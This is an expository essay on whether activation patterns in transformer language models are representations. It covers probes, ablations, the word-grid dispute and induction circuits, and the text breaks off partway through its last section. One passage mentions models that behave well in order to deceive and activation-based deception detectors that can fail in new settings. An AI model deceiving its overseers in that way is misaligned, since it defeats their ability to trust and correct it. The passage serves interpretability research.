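# Are activation patterns in transformer models representations?

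## Hidden activations and the question of what they represent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next word is. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. Researchers who inspect these values often find patterns that match something they can name, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, or where the pieces are in a board game. They then usually say that the model "represents" the subject's number or the board. That may be right, but it is a stronger claim than it looks. To judge it, we need to know what the values are and be careful about what "represents" means.

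### One prompt followed through a model

Most current language models are transformers, which work on tokens. A token is a whole word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, will come up often. Its developers report in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 32 layers, and vectors of 4,096 numbers. To explain how transformers work, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the prompt "Michael Jordan plays" in *Where is the Mind?*. A good model continues it with "basketball". In this example, each word counts as one token.

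The model first looks up a vector for each token. At this stage the vector for "Jordan" is the same whether the text concerns the player or the river. The three vectors then go through the layers one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to what is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step,

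$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_0$ stands for the vectors from the first lookup and $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*. After layer 26 it consists of the original token vector plus 52 updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that information, once added, stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it. So a piece of information can sit in the stream for many layers while nothing further along makes use of it.

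A *hidden activation* is the vector for one token at one layer. The three-word prompt produces 96 of these vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, which together contain about 393,000 numbers.

The attention part of each layer in this model has 32 attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then takes the average of the values with those weights, multiplies it by a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Information only travels forwards through the text, so the activations at "Michael" are the same whatever word comes next.

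In Beckmann and Butlin's sketch of the example, one attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers there combine the two names and add an association stored in the model's weights, that this person plays basketball. A second head carries the association to the position of "plays", where the final vector gives "basketball" a high probability.

Real models use many more than two heads to move information between positions. In the larger Llama 3 70B, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links from earlier positions into the prediction at token 101 (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens). A hidden activation therefore always contains some information about other tokens. Two words can end up with similar activations because the model has worked out some relation between them, or merely because a head copied one into the position of the other.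 It can be hard to tell which from the vectors alone.

### What lasts and what does not

The matrices that compute queries, keys, values and MLP updates make up the model's *weights*, about eight billion numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Training sets the weights, which then remain "frozen" while the model generates text (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024), so the model applies the same weights at every token. Activations, by contrast, are specific to one run on one text. If the model has a lasting record that Michael Jordan played basketball, that record is in the weights, and the activation at "plays" carries the information only while the model processes this prompt. A claim about an activation pattern therefore applies to a certain model at a certain layer, at certain positions in a certain kind of text, and "the model represents X" omits these details.

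The distinction makes *in-context learning* slightly surprising. Brown and colleagues brought it to wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They gave the model a task with no demonstrations, one, or as many as fitted into its input (typically 10 to 100), and never updated the weights. In a standard example, which also appears in *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), the prompt gives a few English words with their French translations, and the model then translates a new word. The term has since widened, and *Nested Learning* (2025) uses it for any ability of a model to adapt to and learn from a given context. The wider sense is needed here because the material in the prompt need not consist of worked examples.

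*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to picture how a model can learn from a prompt while its weights stay the same. It shows that running a transformer block with some context gives mathematically the same result as running it without that context on slightly altered MLP weights. The altered weights are a way of describing a single pass through the model, and the stored weights don't change. Whatever the model picks up from a prompt therefore has to be in its activations while it runs.

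In-context learning attracts researchers looking for representations because they can invent the material in the prompt. The model cannot have seen that material in training, so any structure it produces in the activations must have formed during the prompt. "Learning" here means only that performance improves as the prompt grows, which could happen because the model worked out a rule or because it got better at copying from earlier in the text.

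### Vehicle and content

The ink lines on a street map represent a city. Philosophers call the lines the *vehicle* and the city the *content*. The two have different properties; for example, only the map can be folded. If a flood destroys a bridge, the map becomes wrong even though the ink hasn't changed.

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, applies the distinction between vehicles and contents to neural networks. The vehicles might be the activations of certain units, or regions and directions in the space of possible activations, and the contents might be things such as dog heads or fur. According to the post, interpretability researchers confuse the two by using the word "feature" both for a direction inside the network and for a property of the picture that the network detects. Barez and colleagues define features as geometric structures in activation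 space that are causally relevant to the concepts they go with, so correlating with dogs is not enough to make a direction a feature.

Distinguishing vehicle from content is especially useful when the supposed vehicle has a shape. Suppose the activations for "apple" and "bird" lie close together. That closeness is a fact about the vehicle, and examining it cannot settle whether the activations also carry the content *apple is next to bird*. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that one can speak of a vehicle without taking a stand on what content it carries, or on whether it carries any. It is sensible to start by speaking of activation patterns in this way.

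Martínez also separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what it represents. Many theorists treat these questions as fairly independent, while others think neither can be answered without the other.

### Two senses of "representation"

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the ordinary usage of "representation" in machine learning as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. In practice, the word is often used more loosely. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, practitioners apply it to any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers. Every hidden activation in the basketball example is uncontroversially a representation in this sense. Landau and Keren don't object to the ordinary usage, which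 they think serves engineers well.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually call a state a representation only if it carries information about something, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Martínez's example of tree rings shows why use matters. The number of rings matches the tree's age in years, so a forester can read the age off a stump. But nothing in the tree uses this information, so it is odd to say that the tree represents its own age. Likewise, when a researcher reads information off a model's activations, the model itself may not use that information.

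The demand for possible error comes from a different worry, that correlation alone cannot account for mistakes. Suppose an observer sees a cow at night, and it triggers the state that horses normally trigger. We would naturally say the observer mistook a cow for a horse. The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* uses this classic philosophical case against methods that rely only on correlation. If the state means whatever it correlates with, then it means "horse, or cow at night", and the observer has made no mistake. Such an account leaves out the possibility of error, which is part of what people normally mean by representing.

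Nicholas Shea, whose work on the subject is among the most influential, says there is still no strong consensus about what representation is. But he sees a family of theories that fit many explanations in cognitive science. These theories appeal to internal states that stand in usable relations to the world and interact in internal processes to carry out some task.

Problems arise when someone uses evidence that a state is a representation in the weaker sense to conclude that it is one in the stronger sense. Landau and Keren find this inference in the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the proposal that large models converge on similar internal encodings because they all approximate one underlying reality. The measurements compare which inputs different models encode as similar, but they don't show what determines the content of any model's states. Landau and Keren allow the inference,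 but hold that whoever makes it must explain what the state represents and why.

### Map or trace?

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how hard it can be to establish what activations represent, even in a very simple setting. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues placed ordinary words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then prompted Llama-3.1-8B with a long walk between neighbouring words, written as a bare sequence of words with no picture or description of the grid. As the walk grew longer, the model got good at predicting a valid next word, and its averaged activations for the words, plotted in two dimensions, formed the grid.

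Park and colleagues took the result to show that models can reorganise their representations to fit meanings given only in the prompt. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes a simpler explanation. The model can do the task by copying, since any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk is a correct answer after "apple" now. Part of the copying mechanism mixes each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. Averaged over many steps, this mixing would produce a grid pattern in the activations whether or not the model used that pattern.

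Arditi disagrees with Park and colleagues about a matter of fact, not just about the meaning of "representation". Both sides accept that the activations change and that the grid appears, so they hardly disagree about representation in the engineering sense. But Park and colleagues also say that the reorganisation "allows the model to perform well" on the task, and Arditi denies that the pattern has this effect. Experiments can provide evidence about whether it does.

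Results so far are mixed. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have difficulty using such patterns in a new task. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the relevant part of the activations in a replication and reports that it matters causally for predicting neighbours. The two findings may be compatible, because later layers could use a trace that began as a by-product of copying.

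The inference from a matching pattern to a representation matters more in AI safety than it does for a grid of sixteen words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI safety requires knowing a system's goals and its models of the world, and that finding which concepts are active is not enough. A system that believes a war has broken out and a system that wants one would both presumably contain some pattern associated with war. Barez and colleagues see studying a model's internals as one hope for safer AI, because safety measures based only on behaviour are not robust against a model that behaves well in order to deceive.

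Whether a model uses an activation pattern matters when engineers rely on that pattern to monitor or change the model's behavior. An engineer who finds a pattern that accompanies deception can use it to detect deception for as long as the correlation holds. But if the pattern plays no part in producing the deception, changing it will not make the model honest, and the correlation may fail without warning in a new setting.

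A claim that an activation pattern is a representation can go wrong at several points, and checking them in order saves work. The word "representation" is used loosely, so the first step is to set a standard for what counts as one and try it on the induction circuit, a mechanism researchers already understand well. The next is to measure how closely the activations match the proposed structure, and to check whether averaging or plotting in two dimensions created that structure. Even if the pattern is real, a simpler mechanism may still explain it. Only interventions on the activations can show whether the model relies on the pattern. Finding out whether the information is available beyond the original task requires testing the model on a different one. After these checks, it makes sense to ask what exactly the pattern represents and what would count as an error in it. Claims about world models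 or beliefs require all of this and further evidence.

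## Choosing a standard: what a state must do to count as a representation

The statement that a language model represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural could mean several things. It may mean only that the model's activations differ between singular and plural subjects. It may also mean that the model uses this difference to choose a verb form, or that the model can be wrong internally, for example by treating a singular subject as plural. These claims need different evidence, so the statement is hard to judge without knowing which one is meant.

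### Information, usability and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation" into three levels.

At Level 1, a state represents any feature it carries information about. The only requirement is a statistical dependence between the state and the feature that is not spurious. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and every hidden layer of a neural network represents the network's input. This is close to how engineers ordinarily use the word, and it suits much of their work. Researchers don't have to settle whether an encoding should be called a representation before asking whether it keeps everything a task needs and discards the rest.

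Level 1 cannot account for misrepresentation, though. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. Intuitively, this person's visual system misrepresents where things are. But its states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so by the Level 1 standard they misrepresent nothing. Level 1 also doesn't narrow down what a state represents. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so at Level 1 it represents all three. And because statistical dependence runs both ways, Level 1 implies that causes represent their effects.

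Level 2 adds that the system could use the information. This has two parts: the information must bear on the system's goals, and it must be in a format that something downstream could read. One can have either without the other. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, which is useful for many tasks, but only a very complicated decoder could extract it. Conversely, a rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form when the texture is no help in finding the food. (If the rat wants to climb out, the texture does matter, so what counts as useful depends on how the researcher describes the task.)

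A typical Level 2 study trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a feature from the activations. The probe is usually linear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of the activations and checks which side of a threshold the result falls on. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a later layer could plausibly use. Level 2 also helps explain why networks need many layers. A later layer as a whole can't contain more information about the input than an earlier one, since processing can only preserve or lose information. But a feature that no linear probe can find early on may be easy to find later, because the layers in between have put it in a usable format.

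Philosophers of science would call the result a "how possibly" explanation, because it describes a way the system could be doing the task. But the researcher chose the task, the feature and the decoder, and the system may contain nothing that reads the state in that way. The state might have no effect at all. Level 2 does allow for a kind of error. If the task is to spot other people, then a brain region that responds to an electrical outlet as if it were a face has made a mistake, relative to the task the researcher attributed to it.

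At Level 3, a state is a representation only if the system uses it. Suppose a subject watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system carry potentially useful information about the motion of single dots or clusters, but only some of it may affect the judgement. Neuroscientists say that an area called MT represents motion direction partly because intervening there changes a monkey's decisions.

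Such interventions are difficult in a brain but much easier in a transformer, where a researcher can read and overwrite every activation. Level 3 has another problem in both systems, because an effect on behaviour doesn't establish what a state is about. Biologists have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but they still argue about whether its states represent food or small moving objects. Not every effect counts, either. A stroke might change how the frog hunts, but not because of what the damaged states were about. Level 3 also leaves out information that a system has stored but can't yet act on. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound. The phrase starts to guide their behaviour only as they learn the language.

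They therefore say that the later levels are "not necessarily more correct". An engineer who wants to reuse a model's activations for a new task needs the right information in a readable format, whether or not the original model ever used it, while one who wants to change what the model does needs Level 3. The levels aren't nested, because an experiment can show that a state drives behaviour when nobody knows its format.

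The levels also help explain how people come to treat evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one. At a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representation and at which level they publish. In this informal poll, where people put stickers on a grid, some reported thinking at a higher level than they publish, and no one reported the reverse. A researcher who thinks in terms of use and publishes probe results can easily leave readers thinking the results are about use.

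### Three tests, tried on singular and plural

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation that researchers can turn into experiments. A pattern of activations must bear information about a property, such as being plural. The model must use that information to perform a task. And it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property on some input.

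The criterion about use requires the system to use the information that a pattern carries. A pattern could carry information about a property and also affect the output without meeting this requirement. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets, and someone can use it to soak up spilled milk, but the information about the streets has no effect on how well it soaks up milk.

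Millière and Buckner illustrate the criteria with grammatical number. A model should continue the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is". The subject is "keys", but "cabinet" is nearer to the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". The hypothesis is that the activations at some layer represent the number of the subject.

To test for information, a researcher collects sentences with labelled subjects, records the activations at that layer, trains a probe to predict "singular" or "plural", and checks it on new sentences. One can express the result as mutual information, which is how much the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the number $Z$:

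$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R).$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty before looking at the activation and $H(Z \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. If half of the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is one bit. A probe that is right 90% of the time leaves at most about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activation carries at least 0.53 bits about whether the subject is singular or plural. A better probe might find more, but a very powerful one might find information that the model could never extract, which is why researchers prefer small probes.

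To test whether the model uses the number information in an activation, the researcher removes that information, leaves everything else as intact as possible, and runs the rest of the model. Removing something to see what a model can no longer do is called *ablation*. If the model made its verbs agree before and now fails to, it was relying on the information. Lasri and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022, and Millière and Buckner report that erasing number information directly impaired the model's agreement.

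The words "as intact as possible" are important because enough damage to any activation will make the model produce the wrong verbs. Changing the value is more informative than deleting it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe such an edit for the prompt "I ate these", where "apples" should normally be a more likely next word than "apple". If editing the activation for "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" the more likely word, the output has changed as we would expect from the proposed content, and general damage would be unlikely to cause that change.

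To test for misrepresentation, the researcher needs a sentence on which the model makes a mistake, such as predicting a plural verb for a singular subject. The activation may still have had the number right and a later layer misused it, so the researcher runs the probe on the activation from this sentence. If the probe's output is "plural", the researcher shifts the activation until the output is "singular", again leaving the rest alone. If the model now predicts a singular verb, there is some evidence that it chose the wrong verb because an internal state was wrong about the subject.

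This is a good procedure, but it doesn't settle what the state represents. Suppose the model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", the probe outputs "singular", and changing the activation to "plural" produces "are". The state might represent the number of the subject, in which case it was wrong, or the number of the nearest noun, in which case it was right, since "cabinet" is singular. The correction would work equally well in either case.

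Sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number can help here. If the state nearly always follows the subject in these sentences, the nearest-noun description fails. That still leaves contrived descriptions on which the state is never wrong, such as "the number of the subject, or of the nearest noun whenever the model is confused". Excluding those requires a theory of what the state has the function of tracking. Millière and Buckner look for that function in the history that shaped the state, which for a language model is its training. They therefore treat the test for misrepresentation as a diagnostic that can be applied once a theory has supplied a standard of correctness. They credit Chalmers with the related point that the possibility of misrepresentation is more a requirement on a good theory of content than a principle for determining content.

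Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions, arguing that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver who holds a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine on the highways. Both points are true, but they don't seem to count against Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The second driver's map meets that criterion because it is wrong about the side streets.

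Yetman's other objection to Harding is harder to answer. Harding's criteria tie representation to a task, so the activations represent grammatical number *for the purpose of verb agreement*. Yetman argues that if someone has a map of Toronto, it should help explain how they get between any two points in the city, not just how they make one trip. If a pattern helps with one task and fails on another, the model may represent the feature only for the first task by Harding's criteria, while by Yetman's, success on a single narrow task may not be enough to establish a representation at all.

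### Do language models pass?

Goldstein and Levinstein give the most confident yes. From a survey of philosophical theories they draw five conditions:

1. Internal states carry information about the world.
2. These states cause the system's behaviour.
3. Reasoning with them follows patterns familiar from ordinary human thought.
4. The relations among the states mirror the relations among the things they represent.
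5. A selection process, something like evolution, produced them.

They argue that language models meet all five. For information and causation, their main case is a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those activations changed the model's next move. For structure, they cite Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave GPT-3 examples of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum and found that it could often name colours from another part. For selection, they compare training to evolution, because training favours weights that reduce the model's prediction error.

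The evidence about reasoning looks thinner. In one of the studies they use, Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-4 short stories about objects, such as a bundle of cloth on a stick made for wiping up water, and tested whether it would call the object a mop. GPT-4's answers, like those of human subjects, depended more on the object's physical structure and how people used it than on what it was made for. GPT-4 might therefore have a causal model of what makes something a mop, but the study looked only at its answers, and Musker and Pavlick do not draw that conclusion.

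The evidence for the five conditions also comes from different systems, including a small Othello network, GPT-3, GPT-4 and a network that learned modular arithmetic. It supports the general claim that networks of this kind can have such states, but it doesn't establish that any particular pattern in a particular model meets all five conditions, which is usually what a reader has to judge.

Yetman concludes, more modestly, that representations drive the behaviour of language models in part, or some of the time. For Yetman, a state counts as a representation if it carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman stays neutral on whether the four conditions are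 also necessary.

The next step in the argument is to rule out the rival explanation, that language models work like look-up tables, which store a list of inputs with an output for each. Such a system should fail on unfamiliar inputs, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 is no help with 13 × 13. Yetman also uses the colour experiment, including a control that makes it much more persuasive. Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space, so that the colour codes were paired with different names but the distances and directions among the colours stayed the same. The model is unlikely to have seen these pairings in training. The correct name for a rotated colour was among its top three answers 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the true pairings and 13% for random ones.

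That is good evidence against pure memorisation, but it is weaker evidence of representation. One of Yetman's examples helps show why. Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to pick up the children, and she has never driven to the school from where she is. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to work in her town. We can't tell which from her success alone, and Yetman concludes that researchers have to look inside the model. The colour result is also purely behavioural.

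Copying from earlier in the prompt, as Arditi proposes for the word grid, may be a third option besides memorising answers and representing the structure that generated a sequence. It works on sequences the model never saw in training, so it isn't a table of memorised answers, but it is far from obvious that a model that copies this way represents the underlying structure.

Landau and Keren are more sceptical. They think current claims about representation in large models don't yet meet the stricter philosophical standard. Researchers would still have to identify the states that carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at tasks, and account for their causal role in the model. Their main target is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, against which they can cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between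 activations and a target property grows as models get larger. When Gröger's team controlled for this, many of the reported similarities between models disappeared, though some more local ones remained. A large model can therefore appear to encode a property partly because it has so many activations to search through.

This conflicts less with Goldstein and Levinstein than it seems to. Experiments that edit a model's activations supply some of what Landau and Keren say is missing. One could accept that the Othello network represents its board and still reject the idea that large models are converging on a representation of reality.

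Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any physical system comes to have representations and sets a higher bar for what counts as one. A state must be directed at some target, and the system's further operations must depend on what the state is about, not merely on its position in a statistical space. The state must also be able to be wrong, in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation and not just in an observer's judgement.

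According to Wu, the main theories of mind take such states for granted even when used to explain their origin. Theories that base content on evolutionary history, for example, start with a mechanism whose outputs already guide the rest of the organism. They can explain why a state has one content and not another, but not how anything first came to use its states as guides. Applying the same theory to that earlier step raises the same question again, and so on.

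A model can still be tested despite the presupposition problem, because one can often find out that a system has a property before anyone can explain how it got it. Wu gives no verdict on language models. They clearly encode statistical regularities in text, but it is an open question whether their states do more than that. Wu suggests looking at cases where the statistics and the content would lead to different answers, and cites studies in which models did badly on such cases. But those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models, which reason much better.

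Wu's requirement about error is stricter than Harding's. In the grammatical-number experiment, the researcher notices the wrong verb, inspects the activation and corrects it. The procedure gives no reason to think that the model itself detects a mistake. Evidence of that would be a process in the model that checks the state against the sentence and revises the state when the two don't match.

Some philosophers set an even stricter standard. Millière and Buckner mention Krakauer (2025), who holds that a representation must play a role in conscious, deliberate thought, such as planning and imagination, that is detached from whatever stimulus is present. On this view, a language model's activations aren't candidates for representations, so there is no need to test them experimentally.

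### Is there a fact of the matter?

Other philosophers doubt that there is any deep fact here to discover. Frances Egan treats content as a gloss that scientists put on a computation to help explain what it achieves. As Wu summarises the position, a claim about content is a theoretical posit and doesn't describe an intrinsic property of the state. On this view, saying that a cell represents an edge is a useful interpretation of what the cell does, and the cell has no additional property of "being about edges".

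Baker and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at scientific practice. They find so many legitimate notions of representation that they see little point in asking which is the real one. They contrast this with pain, because whether an animal is really in pain matters for its welfare.

This position is reasonable and should make some disputes less heated, but it doesn't resolve the one about the word grid. As Baker and colleagues note, one can still ask whether a system really has the structure that a theory attributes to it. Someone who follows Egan could say that "the model represents the grid" is a helpful gloss if the pattern guides the model's predictions, but explains nothing about them if the pattern merely accompanies them. So Park and colleagues still have a factual disagreement with Arditi. On this view, though, once all the causal facts are known, there is no further question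 about whether the pattern is really *about* the grid.

A different complaint is that the weaker standards make representation trivial. Yetman quotes William Ramsey, who objects that researchers now apply the term "representation" to essentially any causal step between a network's input and output. Ramsey says this is turning the representational theory of mind into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

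The objection is strong against anyone who infers how a model works from a Level 1 representation. After a model has read a long walk on a grid, its activations are a function of that walk, and the walk contains plenty of information about which words are neighbours. It would be surprising if the activations carried none of that information, so they almost certainly represent the grid at Level 1.

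Baker and colleagues can reply that the weak standard serves other purposes. A researcher comparing two ways of compressing images, for example, needs a word for the compressed version but not a theory of error. This seems right, so the triviality objection limits what one can infer from the weak standard without refuting it.

Ramsey's complaint also applies to Level 3 if the standard requires only that changing a state changes the output, because every activation on the path from prompt to prediction is causally relevant to the prediction. The output must change in a way that fits the proposed content, as when an edit from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely than "apples".

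### What to look for in the word grid

Park and colleagues said that the reorganised activations "allow" the model to do its task well. This is a claim about use, so a successful probe or a clear picture of the grid can't establish it. The table gives an observation that would satisfy each standard in this case. A pattern could meet the standard of use but not the standard of usable information if the model reads it in a way that no simple probe does.

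| Standard | Observation that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Information | Knowing a word's activation makes it possible to guess its neighbours on the grid better than chance. |
| Usable information | A simple probe recovers a word's neighbours or its place on the grid, and this information would help with predicting the next word. |
| Use | Moving a word's activation to another place in the pattern, while leaving the rest alone, makes the model predict the neighbours of the new place. |
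| Misrepresentation | When the model predicts a word that isn't a neighbour, the activation is in the wrong place, and moving it to the right place corrects the prediction. There is also an independent reason to think that the pattern has the function of tracking the grid. |
| Robust behaviour | The same pattern helps the model answer various questions about the grid, such as how many steps apart two words are, and continues to do so after small changes to the prompt. |
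| Error within the system | Some process in the model detects that the pattern conflicts with the walk and revises the pattern. |
| Content as a gloss | The pattern guides the model's predictions, and describing it as a map explains them better than describing the model as copying from earlier in the walk. |

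## A well-understood case: the signals inside an induction circuit

Standards for representation are easiest to test on a mechanism that researchers can follow from start to finish. The best candidate in a language model is the *induction circuit*, a pair of attention heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern. Researchers can write down nearly every step of this circuit in small models, but they can still disagree about whether the signal that passes from one head to the other represents anything.

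### From A B C A to B

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A. B followed A earlier, so B is a reasonable guess for the next token. To make that guess, the model has to find the earlier A, move one place to the right and copy the token there. A single ordinary attention head can't easily do this, because the key at B's position would normally contain information about B, which doesn't match a query from A.

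The circuit gets around this with a *previous-token head*. In an earlier layer, this head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. At B's position it adds a vector that works like a tag, "comes after A". In a later layer, the *induction head* at the second A has a query that matches this tag, so it attends to B's position and raises the probability of B. ("Tag" is just a convenient name here. Whether the vector has any content is a separate question.)

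Elhage and colleagues, who described the circuit in December 2021, treat an attention head as two separable operations. Its queries and keys determine where information comes from, and its values and output matrix determine what moves. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ and $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The weight that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the update it then adds, are

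$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \Delta x_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

where softmax is the step that turns the scores into weights.

Now write $e_A$ for the initial vector of token A, and $P$ for the product $W_O W_V$ in the previous-token head. Leaving out all other updates, the residual streams at B, C and the second A become

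$$x_2 = e_B + P e_A, \qquad x_3 = e_C + P e_B, \qquad x_4 = e_A + P e_C.$$

The term $Pe_A$ is the tag at B's position. The position of the first A also has a tag, because a special start token comes before it.

In the simplest version of the circuit, the induction head at position 4 takes its query from $e_A$ and its keys from the tags. Its score for position $j$ is then roughly

$$s_{4j} = \frac{(W_Q\, e_A)\cdot(W_K P\, e_{\mathrm{prev}(j)})}{\sqrt{d}},$$

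where $\mathrm{prev}(j)$ is the token before position $j$. Training has shaped these matrices so that the score is high when the two tokens are the same. To use made-up numbers, let a match score 5 and everything else 0. There are five positions, counting the start token, so B's position gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or about 97%. The induction head therefore adds roughly $W_O W_V e_B$ to the stream at the second A, using its own matrices. At the end, the model scores each possible next token $t$ by comparing the stream with a vector $u_t$, and $u_t \cdot W_O W_V e_B$ is highest when $t$ is B.

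If A had occurred three times, twice before B and once before D, the matching positions would share the attention weight, and B would get about twice as much as D. The head attends to the same positions whatever token B is, so the circuit works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. Most tags have no effect on any given prediction. For example, C's position carries the tag "comes after B", which makes no difference here but would if the next token were B.

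### Finding the circuit and explaining how it forms

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When a token recurs, the head must attend to the token that followed it the first time and raise that token's score. Olsson and colleagues use random tokens because in ordinary English a head could look successful by attending to words that would plausibly come next.

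The usual measure covers only the attention. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$, repeat them as $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and add up the weight that a head places on the correct earlier token:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}.$$

They average this over 1,000 sequences and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. A high score doesn't show that the head found its target through a previous-token tag. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another method, which uses the vector the model adds to the residual stream to mark each token's position. An earlier head at the second A copies the position number of the first A, and the induction head shifts that number forward by one and attends there. This produces the same behaviour without a "comes after A" tag at B's position.

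Elhage and colleagues found the tag method by studying the weights of small models that had attention layers but no MLPs. In a two-layer model, the only second-layer heads that made significant use of the first layer were induction heads, and they all relied on one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. Multiplying a head's matrices together gives a single matrix from tokens to tokens, and mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens match or promote themselves. The induction heads scored near the maximum on this measure for both matching and copying. Elhage and colleagues weren't sure it was the best measure, but together with the heads' behaviour on random sequences, it is convincing evidence that this model uses the tag method.

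Olsson and colleagues then proposed, more broadly, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads appeared during the same period. (A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.) One-layer models, which can't form the two-step circuit, showed neither change.

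The timing could be a coincidence of a sort, since this might be when models learn to combine layers in general. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key was a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's,

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

with training free to adjust the proportion through $\alpha$. This lets a single layer do induction. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before.

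Ablations gave the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the heads clearly contributed, but it was less certain that they accounted for most of it. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 training snapshots of each, so their evidence there was correlational. They fairly described their evidence as "preliminary and indirect".

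In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) helped explain why the circuit forms so suddenly. They trained two-layer models on a small artificial task. Each example contained two handwritten characters with random labels, then one of those characters again, and the model had to give its label. For a long time the models chose between the two labels at random and were right half of the time. Then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

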